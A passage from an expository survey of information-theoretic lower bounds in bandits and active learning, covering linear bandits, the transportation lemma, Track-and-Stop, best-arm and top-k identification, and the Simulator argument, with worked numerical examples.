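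Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, reached similar rates by making the choice of query irrelevant. They assign each of the d coordinates a coin of bias ½ + b or ½ − b. To answer a query at a point x, the oracle picks a coordinate at random and tosses its coin. The result selects one of two simple functions, and the oracle returns that function's value and slope at x. Each answer reveals at most one toss, wherever the learner queries. After T queries, the mutual information between the biases and the answers is at most 16Tb², while identifying the right list of biases takes information of order d. The bounds hold even if the learner sees higher derivatives or a noisy copy of the whole function, because these answers also depend on the biases only through the toss.

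For large T, the two sets of lower bounds on the cube compare as follows, without constants.

| Functions | Queries for error ε, from noisy slopes (Raginsky and Rakhlin) | Error after T queries (Agarwal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex, with bounded slope | d²σ²/ε² | √(d/T) |
| Strongly convex (curving upwards at least as fast as a fixed parabola) | dσ²/ε | 1/T |

An error of √(d/T) corresponds to d/ε² queries, which looks smaller than d²σ²/ε² because the noise assumptions differ. Raginsky and Rakhlin allow variance σ² in each of the d coordinates, whereas these rates from Agarwal and colleagues assume a limit on the total.

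Agarwal and colleagues also treat functions that have a minimiser with at most k nonzero coordinates. If the limit on slopes and noise applies to the largest coordinate, the error for these functions is of order k√(log(d/k)/T), compared with d/√T in general. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, the factor multiplying 1/√T falls from 10,000 to about 26.

### Less information near the answer

A lower bound can be weak if it treats every query as being as informative as possible. Near the minimum of a smooth function, the slope is almost zero, so the answers there are almost pure noise. Raginsky and Rakhlin use this to prove lower bounds for "anytime" algorithms, which always query their current best guess and have a worst-case error that shrinks to zero.

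The proof replaces the average distribution P̄ in the definition of mutual information with pure noise, which can only increase the sum. For strongly convex functions whose slopes do not change too abruptly, round t then adds at most a constant times the current error ε_t to the information. Locating the minimiser well enough for an error of ε_T takes information of order d log(1/ε_T), so ε₁ + … + ε_T must be at least of order log(1/ε_T). The error therefore cannot fall like t^{−a} for any a > 1, because the sum would then stay bounded while log(1/ε_T) grew without limit.

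For f(x) = (x − θ)⁴ on the interval from −1 to 1, the root-mean-square error of anytime algorithms cannot fall faster than T^{−2/3}. A learner free to query anywhere can do much better by putting all its queries at the two endpoints, at least one of which is far from θ and therefore informative. It learns θ to within about 1/√T, so its error falls like T^{−2}.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples an expert should label. Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, begin with examples x that are numbers between 0 and 1. Label 1 is more likely above an unknown threshold θ, and label 0 is more likely below it. The probability of label 1 differs from ½ by about |x − θ|^{κ−1}, so a larger κ means noisier labels near the threshold. The learner's loss is the amount by which its error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate. Ignoring constants and logarithms,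 the best rates for this loss after T labels are:

| κ | Learner chooses the examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | exponentially small in T | 1/T |
| 2 | 1/T | T^{−2/3} |
| 3 | T^{−3/4} | T^{−3/5} |
| very large | about T^{−1/2} | about T^{−1/2} |

The general exponents are κ/(2κ−2) for chosen examples and κ/(2κ−1) for random ones. They come from comparing two thresholds a distance h apart. Near the thresholds, label probabilities differ from 1/2 by about h^{κ−1}, so each label contributes a divergence of about h^{2κ−2}. If T · h^{2κ−2} is about 1, the learner cannot reliably tell the thresholds apart, and confusing them increases its error by about h^κ. Random examples fall in the informative region only a fraction h of the time, which adds 1 to the denominator of the exponent.

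The two instances must agree away from the thresholds, because otherwise the learner would query wherever they differ most. Raginsky and Rakhlin avoid constructing such a pair by using many thresholds and comparing each label with a fair coin toss. This gives the same exponent when κ is between 1 and 2 and the learner always queries its current estimate.

With d-dimensional examples, the threshold becomes a surface, and the learner has to locate many parts of it. Let α measure the smoothness of the surface and set ρ = (d−1)/α. A surface with bumps of height h has room for about h^{−ρ} of them, each present or absent independently of the rest. The learner can use only about T · h^ρ labels on each bump, and the exponent falls to κ/(2κ+ρ−2), compared with κ/(2κ+ρ−1) for random examples. With d = 3, α = 2 and κ = 2, the rates are T^{−2/3} for chosen examples and T^{−1/2} for random ones. Castro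 and Nowak give an algorithm that attains the rate for chosen examples up to a logarithmic factor.

### Linear bandits and the factor d

In a linear bandit, an action is a list of d numbers a = (a₁, …, a_d), and its mean reward is a₁θ₁ + … + a_dθ_d for an unknown list θ. For example, a web page might have d features with two versions each, where a_i = 1 or a_i = −1 selects the version of feature i and θ_i measures how much that choice matters. The actions are the 2^d corners of a cube, and in the best action each a_i has the same sign as θ_i. We assume the noise is normal with variance 1.

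Lattimore and Szepesvári use the idea behind Assouad's lemma to prove a lower bound for this problem. Let each θ_i be 1/√T or −1/√T, and fix any algorithm. Let p_i(θ) be the probability, when θ is the true parameter, that the algorithm chooses the wrong sign in coordinate i in at least half of the rounds.

Now flip the sign of θ_i and leave the other coordinates alone. The mean reward of every action changes by exactly 2/√T, up or down. One round therefore has divergence (2/√T)²/2 = 2/T, and the whole history has divergence 2, whatever the algorithm does. An algorithm that chooses the wrong sign in fewer than half of the rounds before the flip chooses it in more than half after the flip. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives

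p_i(θ) + p_i(θ⁽ⁱ⁾) ≥ ½ e^{−2}.

Averaged over all 2^d parameters, p_i is therefore at least ¼e^{−2}. Adding over the coordinates shows that the average of p₁ + … + p_d is at least (d/4)e^{−2}, so some θ has a sum at least this large. Each wrong sign costs 2/√T per round, and being wrong in half of the rounds costs √T. For that θ,

R_T(θ) ≥ √T · Σ_i p_i(θ) ≥ (e^{−2}/4) · d√T ≈ 0.034 d√T.

If actions may also lie inside the cube, the proof gives half this constant. Known algorithms match the rate d√T up to logarithmic factors.

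Halving the coordinates to ±1/(2√T) improves the constant. The divergence between neighbours drops to ½, so by Pinsker's inequality the expected fraction of rounds with the wrong sign in coordinate i is at least ¼, averaged over the parameters. Each such round adds 1/√T to the regret, so summing over the d coordinates gives an average regret of at least d√T/4.

A two-point argument modelled on the √(KT) proof gives a smaller lower bound. The reference is θ = 0, and every coordinate of the alternative is c or −c, with signs chosen based on the algorithm. For a typical choice of signs, the positive and negative terms of Σ_i a_iθ_i largely cancel, so the divergence over T rounds is about Tdc²/2. This is small only if c is at most of order 1/√(dT). With c = 1/(2√(dT)), applying Pinsker's inequality in the same way gives a regret of at least √(dT)/4 on some alternative.

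| Instances compared | Lower bound | For d = 100, T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed pair that differs in one coordinate | √T/4 | 25 |
| θ = 0 and an alternative chosen to suit the algorithm | √(dT)/4 | 250 |
| All 2^d corners, one coordinate at a time | d√T/4 | 2,500 |

In the comparison with θ = 0, all d coordinates change at once, and the total divergence must stay small. Assouad's argument only requires the divergence to be that small for each coordinate separately, so the coordinates can be √d times larger. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (Chen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in terms of sample size. Finding an action within ε of the best takes order d²/ε² observations, but the bound that generalises the two-point method gives only d/ε².

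According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, Dani and co-authors proved the first lower bound of order d√T in 2008, for actions that combine points from several two-dimensional discs. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved one for the unit sphere in 2010. The sphere and the unit ball are harder to analyse than the cube because the squares of an action's coordinates sum to at most 1, so a learner that makes one coordinate large to test it must keep the others small. Lattimore and Szepesvári's proof for the ball stops counting coordinate i once the squared values of a_i played so far sum to T/d. Until then, the history contains little information about the sign of θ_i, which gives a lower bound of d√T/(16√3) whenever d ≤ 2T.

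If only p of the d coordinates of θ are nonzero, the learner may in effect be playing p bandits at once, each with d/p arms, and observing only the sum of their rewards. The lower bound is then √(pdT)/8. For p = 1, this bound has the same order as the one for an ordinary bandit with d arms.

### The obstacle that remained

The cube proof works because every action is equally informative about the sign of each θ_i. The algorithm's choices therefore don't affect the divergence of 2, and the proof can ignore them. In an ordinary bandit, the divergence depends on which arms the algorithm pulls, which makes Fano's inequality harder to apply.

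Suppose one of K arms has mean Δ and the others have mean 0, with normal rewards of variance 1, and the learner must find the good arm. The learner needs order K/Δ² pulls. Raginsky and Rakhlin's method bounds the information from each pull by the largest possible divergence, Δ²/2. The mutual information after T pulls is then at most TΔ²/2, and Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of only order (log K)/Δ² pulls. This is the number of rounds, up to a constant, that a learner would need if it saw every arm's reward in each round.

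It is hard to count the information more carefully. The mutual information averages over histories from all K instances, and under instance i a good algorithm soon finds arm i and pulls it most of the time. To show that the history reveals little about i, we would first have to show that the algorithm rarely finds arm i, which is what the proof is meant to show. The √(KT) proof avoids this circularity by counting pulls only under a reference instance, where arm i is no better than the other arms.

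The separation condition causes a different difficulty, because it must hold for every possible decision, including those the algorithm never makes. For example, in a bandit where more than half of the arms are optimal, any two instances share an optimal arm, so no two satisfy the condition, yet the minimax regret still grows roughly like √T. A later framework by Chen and colleagues removed both obstacles. They call the classical condition "stringent" and replace it with one that depends on the algorithm.

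## One inequality for stopping times and best-arm identification, 2014 to 2019

The divergence decomposition used in the √(KT) proof applies to a fixed number of rounds, but a learner searching for the best arm decides when to stop. In 2014 Kaufmann and colleagues combined the decomposition with Wald's treatment of stopping times and the data processing inequality. Later authors could use the resulting inequality to prove many bandit lower bounds in a few lines.

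### The transportation lemma

Fix an algorithm and two instances ν and ν′ such that, for every arm a, the distributions ν_a and ν′_a give probability zero to the same events. Let τ be a stopping time, which is a moment that the learner can recognise from the data so far. It might be round T, the round in which the algorithm announces its answer, or the round in which arm 3 pays out for the tenth time. If τ is finite with probability 1, then for every event E that depends only on the history up to τ,

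Σ_a E_ν[N_a(τ)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ kl( P(E), P′(E) ).

The left-hand side is the mean under ν of the log-likelihood ratio L_τ of the history up to τ. This follows by applying the proof of Wald's identity to each arm separately, which works because the algorithm decides on each pull before observing its reward.

The right-hand side comes from a change of measure at the random time τ. On the part of E where τ = n, the ordinary identity for n rounds applies, and summing over n gives P′(E) = E_ν[1_E · exp(−L_τ)]. Jensen's inequality, applied to E and to its complement, then shows that the mean of L_τ is at least kl(P(E), P′(E)).

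For example, suppose two instances differ only in coin 2, which has bias 0.5 under ν and 0.6 under ν′. If an algorithm reports "coin 2 is fair" with probability 0.9 under ν and 0.2 under ν′, it must toss coin 2 at least kl(0.9, 0.2)/0.0204 ≈ 56 times on average under ν. The bound holds however the algorithm chooses its tosses and decides when to stop.

In *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, Garivier and Kaufmann (2016) call the inequality a transportation lemma because its left-hand side measures how far the arms move from ν to ν′. They note that Combes and Proutiere independently introduced the same kind of argument in 2014.

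Earlier proofs, such as those of Lai and Robbins and of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, used hand-picked events and bounded the probability of each one separately. With the lemma, one picks two instances and a single event, usually that the algorithm returns a particular answer. The algorithm's guarantee then bounds the probability of that event under both instances.

The constants improve as well. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the only earlier lower bound for finding several best arms at once was a worst-case result with a constant of 1/18,375. Their own bound applies to each instance and has no such constant. For a single best arm, numbered 1, with arm 2 the runner-up, it is

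E_ν[τ] ≥ [ 1/KL(ν_1, ν_2) + Σ_{a≥2} 1/KL(ν_a, ν_1) ] · kl(1−δ, δ).

Each term comes from an alternative that changes one arm, either raising arm a's mean just above arm 1's or lowering arm 1's mean just below arm 2's. The proof assumes that the class contains distributions with these means, as the Bernoulli and Poisson families do.

### The characteristic time

Changing one arm at a time does not give the best bound. Suppose two normal arms have variance 1 and means 0.1 and 0, and let δ = 0.05, so that kl(1−δ, δ) = 2.65. Lowering arm 1's mean by 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.005 per pull, so the algorithm must pull arm 1 at least 530 times on average. Raising arm 2's mean by 0.1 gives the same bound for arm 2, so the algorithm needs at least 1,060 pulls in total on average.

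Now move both arms to the midpoint, with arm 2 just ahead. Each mean changes by only 0.05, so a pull of either arm has a divergence of about 0.00125. By the lemma,

0.00125 · ( E_ν[N_1(τ)] + E_ν[N_2(τ)] ) ≥ 2.65,

and the algorithm needs at least 2,120 pulls in all. If the learner knew both means and had to decide only which arm had which, Wald's bound would be 530 pulls. Not knowing them makes the bound four times as large.

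Garivier and Kaufmann extended the argument to any number of arms by using all the alternatives at once. Suppose ν has a unique best arm, and let Alt(ν) be the set of instances in the class with a different best arm. The lemma, applied to the event that the algorithm names the best arm of ν, gives

Σ_a E_ν[N_a(τ)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ kl(1−δ, δ) for every ν′ in Alt(ν).

If w_a is the share of pulls that arm a receives, the same steps as in Chernoff's design problem give

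E_ν[τ] ≥ T*(ν) · kl(1−δ, δ), where 1/T*(ν) = max_w inf_{ν′ in Alt(ν)} Σ_a w_a KL(ν_a, ν′_a).

The number T*(ν) is the characteristic time. The alternatives here form a continuum, unlike the finite list in Chernoff's original problem, and many of them are close to a tie.

When a single mean parameter determines each arm's distribution, as with Bernoulli arms or normal arms of known variance, the inner minimum has a simple solution. To make arm a overtake arm 1, the cheapest change moves both means to their average, weighted by w_1 and w_a, and leaves the other arms alone. For normal arms with variance σ² and gap Δ_a, the resulting divergence per pull is

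( w_1 w_a / (w_1 + w_a) ) · Δ_a² / (2σ²).

With two arms, this is largest when the shares are equal, and it then equals Δ²/(8σ²). For a gap of 0.1 and unit variance, the characteristic time is therefore 800, and multiplying it by 2.65 gives the 2,120 pulls found above. An algorithm that gave arm 1 four-fifths of the pulls would need at least 3,312.

At the best shares of pulls, the divergence is the same for every rival of arm 1, because an algorithm with more evidence against one rival than another could improve by moving some pulls from the first to the second. Adding a third arm with mean −0.1 to the example gives the following figures.

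| Shares of arms 1, 2 and 3 | Divergence per pull if arm 2 overtakes | Divergence per pull if arm 3 overtakes | Pulls needed at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.00083 | 0.00333 | at least 3,180 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.00125 | 0 | no finite number |
| 47%, 46%, 7% | 0.00117 | 0.00117 | at least 2,271 |

The third arm raises the characteristic time only from 800 to 857, because a few pulls are enough to rule it out. In general T*(ν) has no closed formula, but Garivier and Kaufmann show how to compute it by solving a few equations in one unknown. For normal arms of equal variance, they also prove that T*(ν) is at most twice the sum obtained by changing one arm at a time. In the three-arm example that sum is 450.

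The best arm need not receive the most pulls. For coins with biases 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the best shares of pulls are about 39%, 42% and 19%. For two normal arms with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, Kaufmann and colleagues show that the best shares are proportional to the standard deviations and that the characteristic time is 2(σ₁ + σ₂)²/Δ². With standard deviations 1 and 3 and a gap Δ of 0.1, the characteristic time is 3,200, whereas the bound for an algorithm that alternates between the arms is 4,000. Alternating at most doubles the bound.

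The alternatives used to prove the regret bounds leave the best arm's distribution unchanged, because a low-regret algorithm pulls that arm almost all the time. In best-arm identification, a pull of the best arm counts as much as any other, so alternatives that change its distribution matter too.

### Track-and-Stop

The maximisation that defines T*(ν) also determines the share of pulls that a good algorithm should give each arm. The learner does not know ν, so after t pulls Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, computes the best shares w*_a for the current estimates of the means. It then pulls the arm furthest behind its target, which is the one with the largest t·w*_a − N_a(t).

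Like the algorithm of Gupta and colleagues, Track-and-Stop needs forced pulls in case early rewards are misleading. If any of the K arms has fewer than √t − K/2 pulls after t rounds, the algorithm pulls such an arm next. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, this guarantees each arm about 95 pulls. These forced pulls rarely matter in practice, but if the second- and third-best arms are equal, an algorithm without them might never stop.

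The stopping rule uses the same minimum as the lower bound, with observed values in place of unknown ones. Let μ̂_a be the average reward of arm a so far, and d(x, y) the divergence between arms with means x and y. The algorithm computes

Z(t) = inf over λ of Σ_a N_a(t) · d(μ̂_a, λ_a),

where λ runs over the lists of means under which the current leader is not the best arm. Z(t) measures how much better the data fit the leader's being best than any rival's being best. For Bernoulli arms, the algorithm stops and names the leader once Z(t) exceeds log(2t(K−1)/δ).

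A change of measure shows that this threshold keeps the error probability below δ. Suppose the algorithm stops at time t and wrongly prefers arm a to the best arm. The rewards of those two arms are then at least 2t(K−1)/δ times as probable under the best-fitting biases as under the true ones. Because the best-fitting biases depend on the data, these maximised probabilities do not form a distribution, so the proof replaces them with a fixed mixture over all biases, the Krichevsky–Trofimov distribution. This mixture gives any sequence of n tosses of one coin at least 1/(2√n) times its maximum probability. For the two arms together, the replacement lowers the ratio by a factor of at most 2t. The histories that end in this error are therefore at least (K−1)/δ times as probable under the mixture as under the true biases, so their true probability is at most δ/(K−1). Adding over the K−1 wrong arms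 bounds the total error probability by δ, whatever rule chose the pulls.

On a fixed Bernoulli instance, Track-and-Stop's expected number of pulls divided by log(1/δ) approaches T*(ν) as δ goes to zero, which matches the lower bound to leading order. For other one-parameter exponential families, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that Track-and-Stop can come within any constant factor greater than 1 of the lower bound.

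At ordinary confidence levels, the proof leaves a wide gap between the lower bound and the stopping time. For two coins with biases 0.55 and 0.45, T* is about 200, and the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is 529 tosses. Ignoring random fluctuations, Z(t) grows like t/200 and reaches the threshold after about 2,280 tosses. At δ = 10⁻²⁰, the two figures are about 9,200 and 11,200. In simulations, Garivier and Kaufmann replaced the threshold with log((log t + 1)/δ). Their theory does not cover this smaller threshold, which still seemed more conservative than necessary.

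### Several agents searching together

A recent application is *The Price of Decentralization in Top-K Arm Identification* (Xu, Nguyen and Chang, 2026), which studies how much a team loses when its members cannot communicate. In every round, each of M agents chooses one of A actions, and the combination of their choices, called a joint arm, determines the mean reward. For example, the agents could be laboratories that each control one ingredient of a drug combination. The team has to find the k best of the A^M joint arms with error probability at most δ, and the agents may agree on a plan only in advance.

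The problem has three versions. In the first, the agents all see the same reward but not one another's actions. In the second, they see one another's actions, but each receives its own independent reward. In the third, which is the hardest, rewards are private and actions are hidden.

The lower bound applies the transportation lemma to one joint arm at a time. Let Δ_a be the distance that joint arm a has to move to enter or leave the top k. For normal rewards with variance 1, moving it that far has divergence Δ_a²/2 per pull. Adding the resulting bounds gives

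E_ν[τ] ≥ 2 · Σ_a 1/Δ_a² · log(1/(2.4δ)),

where the last factor is a simple lower bound on kl(1−δ, δ). In an instance with two agents, three actions each and k = 3, the sum is about 109, so the team needs at least 464 rounds at δ = 0.05.

Xu and colleagues state this bound for all three versions, but their argument for private rewards counts only the information in one agent's own rewards, and an agent that can see its teammates' actions may also learn from those. Counting the rewards of all M agents gives a safe bound that is M times smaller. The paper leaves open whether visible actions could make the search nearly as fast as this smaller bound allows.

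The algorithms drop a joint arm once confidence intervals place it below k others. With shared rewards, every agent computes the same intervals, so the team does as well as a single learner. With private rewards and visible actions, an agent whose intervals rule out a joint arm signals this to its teammates by playing a different action. This adds only log M inside the logarithm of the guarantee. In the hardest version, the algorithm doubles the width of every interval, which multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by four.

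Xu and colleagues present this factor of four as a consequence of removing communication, but it does not appear in their lower bound, and their proof shows only that doubling the intervals is enough. Ordinary intervals would seem to be enough too. If all the intervals contain the true means, any agent whose intervals separate the top k from the rest has found the correct set, so all such agents agree. The factor of four is therefore a property of the algorithm, and the lemma gives no reason to think it unavoidable.

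When actions are hidden, an agent that skips a joint arm changes the joint action for everyone and spoils its teammates' data, so the agents must keep to the full schedule. In a simulation with 24 joint arms, the teams in the two easier versions stopped after 82,000 to 88,000 rounds. The hardest version averaged about 1.3 million rounds over only four runs, because the agents kept sampling every joint arm and used wider intervals.

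The number of joint arms matters much less if each agent's action adds its own amount to the mean reward. Suppose each agent's best action is better than its others by Δ, and the team wants the single best joint arm. The alternative now raises the value of one action of one agent by 2Δ, which changes every joint arm containing that action. Each such pull has divergence 2Δ², and the A − 1 inferior actions of that agent never occur in the same pull. The lemma therefore gives

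E_ν[τ] ≥ ( (A−1)/(2Δ²) ) · log(1/(2.4δ)).

The bound does not depend on the number of agents because each pull tests one action of every agent at once. An algorithm in which all agents choose their actions at random matches this bound up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. With five agents and three actions each, the team has 243 joint arms but needs only on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

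### Replacing the event by a bounded variable

In problems about regret there is no final answer, so it is less obvious which event to use in the lemma. When Kaufmann and colleagues rederived the Lai–Robbins bound, they chose the event that the algorithm pulls arm 1 at most T − √T times and bounded its probability with Markov's inequality. Their proof also requires a unique best arm. Garivier and colleagues removed both the event and the restriction. For any quantity Z between 0 and 1 that the history determines, they prove

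Σ_a E_ν[N_a(T)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ kl( E_ν[Z], E_ν′[Z] ).

They call this the fundamental inequality. The proof adds to the history a random number U, uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of everything else. U has the same distribution under both instances, so it doesn't change the divergence. The event that U is at most Z has probability E_ν[Z] under ν and E_ν′[Z] under ν′. Applying the data-processing inequality to this event gives the fundamental inequality, which also holds at stopping times.

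The usual choice is Z = N_a(T)/T, the fraction of rounds in which the algorithm plays arm a. Both sides of the inequality then contain only expected numbers of pulls, which determine regret.

The proof of logarithmic regret becomes very short. Let a be a suboptimal arm of ν, and let ν′ differ from ν only in arm a, whose mean is now above μ*. For any p and q, kl(p, q) ≥ (1−p) log(1/(1−q)) − log 2. The fundamental inequality therefore gives

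E_ν[N_a(T)] · KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ ( 1 − E_ν[N_a(T)]/T ) · log( T / (T − E_ν′[N_a(T)]) ) − log 2.

If the algorithm is consistent, E_ν[N_a(T)]/T goes to zero. Under ν′ every other arm is suboptimal, so the expected number of pulls of the other arms, T − E_ν′[N_a(T)], is eventually below T^b for any b > 0. The right-hand side is then at least (1 − b − o(1)) log T. Dividing by log T, letting b go to zero and choosing the best ν′_a gives Burnetas and Katehakis's bound, 1/K_inf(ν_a, μ*, 𝒟), for any class 𝒟 of reward distributions.

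The same inequality gives numerical bounds at finite T. Suppose two arms have means 0.6 and 0.5, and the alternative raises the second mean to 0.7, which makes the first arm the worse one. If an algorithm pulls the first arm at most 200 times on average in 10,000 rounds of the alternative, it must pull the second arm at least 37 times on average in 10,000 rounds of the original instance.

### Three phases of regret

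Garivier and colleagues use the inequality to describe how regret grows from the first round. At first the learner has too little data to distinguish the arms, so it pulls them about equally often and regret grows linearly. In a transitional phase, it begins to detect the differences. Regret grows logarithmically only after the learner has identified the best arm with high confidence and is confirming it.

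The bound for the linear phase does not need consistency. It assumes only that, on every instance, the algorithm pulls each optimal arm at least T/K times on average, as random play does. Write K_inf for K_inf(ν_a, μ*, 𝒟). Every suboptimal arm a then satisfies

E_ν[N_a(T)] ≥ (T/K) · ( 1 − √(2T · K_inf) ).

For T up to 1/(8K_inf), the algorithm therefore pulls arm a at least half as often as random play would. The proof again uses a ν′ that raises arm a above the others, so under ν′ the algorithm plays arm a in at least a fraction 1/K of the rounds. If the fraction p = E_ν[N_a(T)]/T is at least 1/K, the bound holds. Otherwise, the left-hand side of the fundamental inequality is at most (T/K) · KL(ν_a, ν′_a), and a refined form of Pinsker's inequality gives kl(p, 1/K) ≥ (K/2)(1/K − p)². Together, these bounds imply that p cannot be far below 1/K.

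For Bernoulli arms with means 0.5 and 0.49, the formula guarantees a linear phase of 625 rounds, during which the worse arm gets at least a quarter of the pulls. In simulations of Thompson sampling, the phase probably lasted longer than the bound guarantees.

The guaranteed length does not increase with the number of arms, even though more arms leave fewer pulls for each. A second bound partly corrects this by counting the pulls of all suboptimal arms together. It applies only to algorithms that treat identical optimal arms alike and play the optimal arms at least as often when the other arms get worse. With seven arms whose means range from 0.05 down to 0.043, the bound for the worst arm alone covers 231 rounds, while the collective bound covers 1,619.

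For the logarithmic phase, Garivier and colleagues consider algorithms that pull each suboptimal arm at most a constant times log T/Δ_a² times on every instance. If K_inf changes smoothly as μ* varies, then for large T

E_ν[N_a(T)] ≥ log T / K_inf − O(log log T).

The correction has the right order, since Honda and Takemura had proved an upper bound with a negative term of order log log T for bounded rewards. Regret can therefore be below the Lai–Robbins formula by an amount that grows with T, even though their ratio tends to 1. The transitional phase still has no comparable bound. Kaufmann and Garivier wrote in 2017 that such a bound would be valuable for comparing algorithms that all attain the asymptotic constant, but that it would be technically difficult to prove.

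They also warned that practitioners often misread the Lai–Robbins theorem as a lower bound on regret at every T. In the six-arm simulation by Garivier and colleagues, the means were 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, for which the asymptotic formula is about 16.3 log T. At T = 1,000 the formula gives 112, but choosing arms at random would give a regret of only 27, and this regret would stay below the formula for about 5,200 rounds. They simulated Thompson sampling, whose regret, averaged over 500 runs, rose almost linearly at first and then more slowly.

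## Where comparing two instances falls short, 2016 to 2026

Best-arm identification also has an asymptotic formula that can be inaccurate at ordinary values of δ. The lower bound T*(ν) · kl(1−δ, δ) on the expected number of samples is exact to leading order as δ goes to zero with the instance fixed. At δ = 0.05, however, kl(1−δ, δ) is only 2.65, and the number of samples a learner needs can include much larger terms that do not depend on δ.

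Suppose there are 1,000 normal arms with variance 1. The learner knows that one arm has mean 0.1 and the rest have mean 0, but not which arm is good. In every alternative, the good arm of ν has mean 0 instead, so each pull of that arm adds 0.005 to the divergence. An algorithm that pulled only this arm would satisfy the transportation lemma after 2.65/0.005 = 530 pulls. That is enough to confirm a correct guess, but a learner that doesn't know which arm to test needs far more, and 530 pulls is less than one per arm.

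### The Simulator

In *The Simulator*, Simchowitz, Jamieson and Recht (2017) lower-bounded the number of samples needed to find the good arm. The transportation lemma doesn't capture this number because it counts all the evidence in the history, including what the learner gathers after finding the good arm. Their proof limits the evidence by altering the rewards the algorithm would see later.

Let arm 1 be the best arm of ν and arm 2 a worse one. Their rewards are normal with variance 1, and their means differ by Δ. The alternative ν′ swaps these two arms. We can treat each arm's rewards as a column drawn in advance, so that the s-th pull of an arm reveals the s-th entry of its column. The proof has four steps.

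1. Choose a cut-off n. Keep the first n entries for arms 1 and 2, and replace every later entry in both columns with a new draw from the better of the two distributions. Leave the other columns alone.
2. Under ν, arm 1 already had the better distribution, so only arm 2 changes, and only after n pulls. If the algorithm pulls arm 2 at most n times, its run is just like a run on the real ν. Under ν′ the same is true with the two arms exchanged.
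3. The altered versions of ν and ν′ differ only in the first n entries of two columns. Each entry contributes Δ²/2, so the total divergence is at most nΔ², however long the algorithm runs.
4. On the real instances, the algorithm names arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ under ν and at most δ under ν′. If it rarely pulled the worse arm more than n times, it would behave almost as differently on the altered instances. That is impossible when nΔ² is small.

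In numbers, with N_a the total pulls of arm a and Pinsker's inequality for the last step,

P(N_2 > n) + P′(N_1 > n) ≥ 1 − 2δ − √(nΔ²/2).

For Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 50, the right-hand side is 0.4, so the algorithm pulls the worse arm more than 50 times with probability at least 20%, averaged over the two instances. Adding these probabilities over all n gives at least 0.24/Δ² pulls of each bad arm on average, or about 24 here. With 999 bad arms, the algorithm needs at least about 24,000 pulls in total, whereas the transportation lemma gives a lower bound of only 530. The lemma's bound is larger only when δ is below about 10⁻⁷².

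The result holds on average over all labellings of the arms. It cannot hold for every labelling, because an algorithm might test arm 1 first and finish quickly whenever arm 1 is the good one.

For general gaps Δ_a between the best arm and arm a, Simchowitz and colleagues combine the two bounds. If the learner knows the list of means but not their order, the number of pulls is at least of order

max{ max_a log(1/δ)/Δ_a², Σ_a 1/Δ_a² }.

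An algorithm that knows only the two largest means matches this bound up to constants and doubly logarithmic factors. With equal gaps, the formula has the same order as the number of pulls used by Mannor and Tsitsiklis's procedure for coins with a known list of biases. The bound also holds under any constraint that treats all arms alike, such as requiring the means to be non-negative and add up to 1. At moderate δ, a learner without such knowledge needs about as many pulls.

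Using the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality instead of Pinsker's in the same proof shows that, averaged over labellings, the algorithm pulls any given bad arm more than log(1/(8δ))/Δ² times with probability at least δ. For δ = 0.001 and a gap of Δ = 0.1, that is 483 pulls. An algorithm can therefore find the good arm in few pulls on average and still have a small chance of pulling a bad one many times.

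### Lucky arms and the top-k problem

Comparing two instances at a time also misses the effect of luck among many arms. After n pulls, an arm's average reward is typically off by about 1/√n. Among 1,000 bad arms, the luckiest arm's average is too high by about 3.2/√n. If the best arm's mean reward is 0.1 higher than the others', some bad arm will look as good as the best one until each arm has had about 1,000 pulls.

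Fano's method captures such effects when the data do not depend on the learner. The Simulator makes it usable for adaptive sampling, because the cut-off limits the information in advance. Simchowitz and colleagues consider K − 1 equally bad arms and an error probability of at most 1/8. For any m, with probability at least ¾, at least m arms, including the best one, each receive a number of pulls of order

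log(K/m)/Δ².

The theorem has poor constants and is vacuous unless K exceeds 65,536 m. It is useful because its bound includes a factor of log K that T*(ν) lacks. The observed rewards determine which bad arms look good, so an efficient algorithm has to adapt to them. Sampling the arms in fixed proportions computed from the true means can take more samples than necessary by a factor of log K.

For unequal gaps, the proof needs another idea. Simchowitz and colleagues reweight a bad arm's rewards towards high values, a step called tilting, so that an unusually lucky run looks like a run of draws from the best arm. They then extend the result to the top-k problem, in which the learner must find the k best of K arms. Number the arms from best to worst. For normal rewards of variance 1 and δ ≤ 1/16, the average number of pulls of arm j is at least of order

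- max over m > k of log((m − k + 1)/δ)/(μ_j − μ_m)², if j is one of the top k;
- max over m ≤ k of log((k + 2 − m)/δ)/(μ_j − μ_m)², otherwise.

The proof reduces top-k to simpler problems. An algorithm that finds the top k also identifies top arm j as the best in a group containing j and the K − k bad arms. It also identifies any bad arm as the worst in a group containing that arm and the top k. Each top arm must therefore be distinguished from K − k bad arms that may look good by chance, while each bad arm is compared with only k good ones. For 5 arms out of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 9.9 for each top arm and 4.8 for each bad arm when all top arms are ahead of all others by the same gap.

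These different logarithms led to the algorithm LUCB++. In each round it pulls the arm in its current top k with the lowest lower confidence bound and the arm outside it with the highest upper confidence bound. Its confidence intervals allow an error probability of δ/(2(K − k)) for arms in the current top k and δ/(2k) for the others. An older algorithm, LUCB, corrects for all K arms in every interval. In a simulation with 100,000 arms, k = 5, and means of 0.75 for the top arms and 0.25 for the rest, LUCB took 2.09 times as many samples as LUCB++. A strategy that knew the true means and sampled in the shares prescribed by the asymptotic bound took 3.32 times as many. It used the same stopping rule as LUCB but was slower despite knowing the means, because its fixed shares could not respond to arms whose samples happened to be high.

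### Not knowing the size of the gaps

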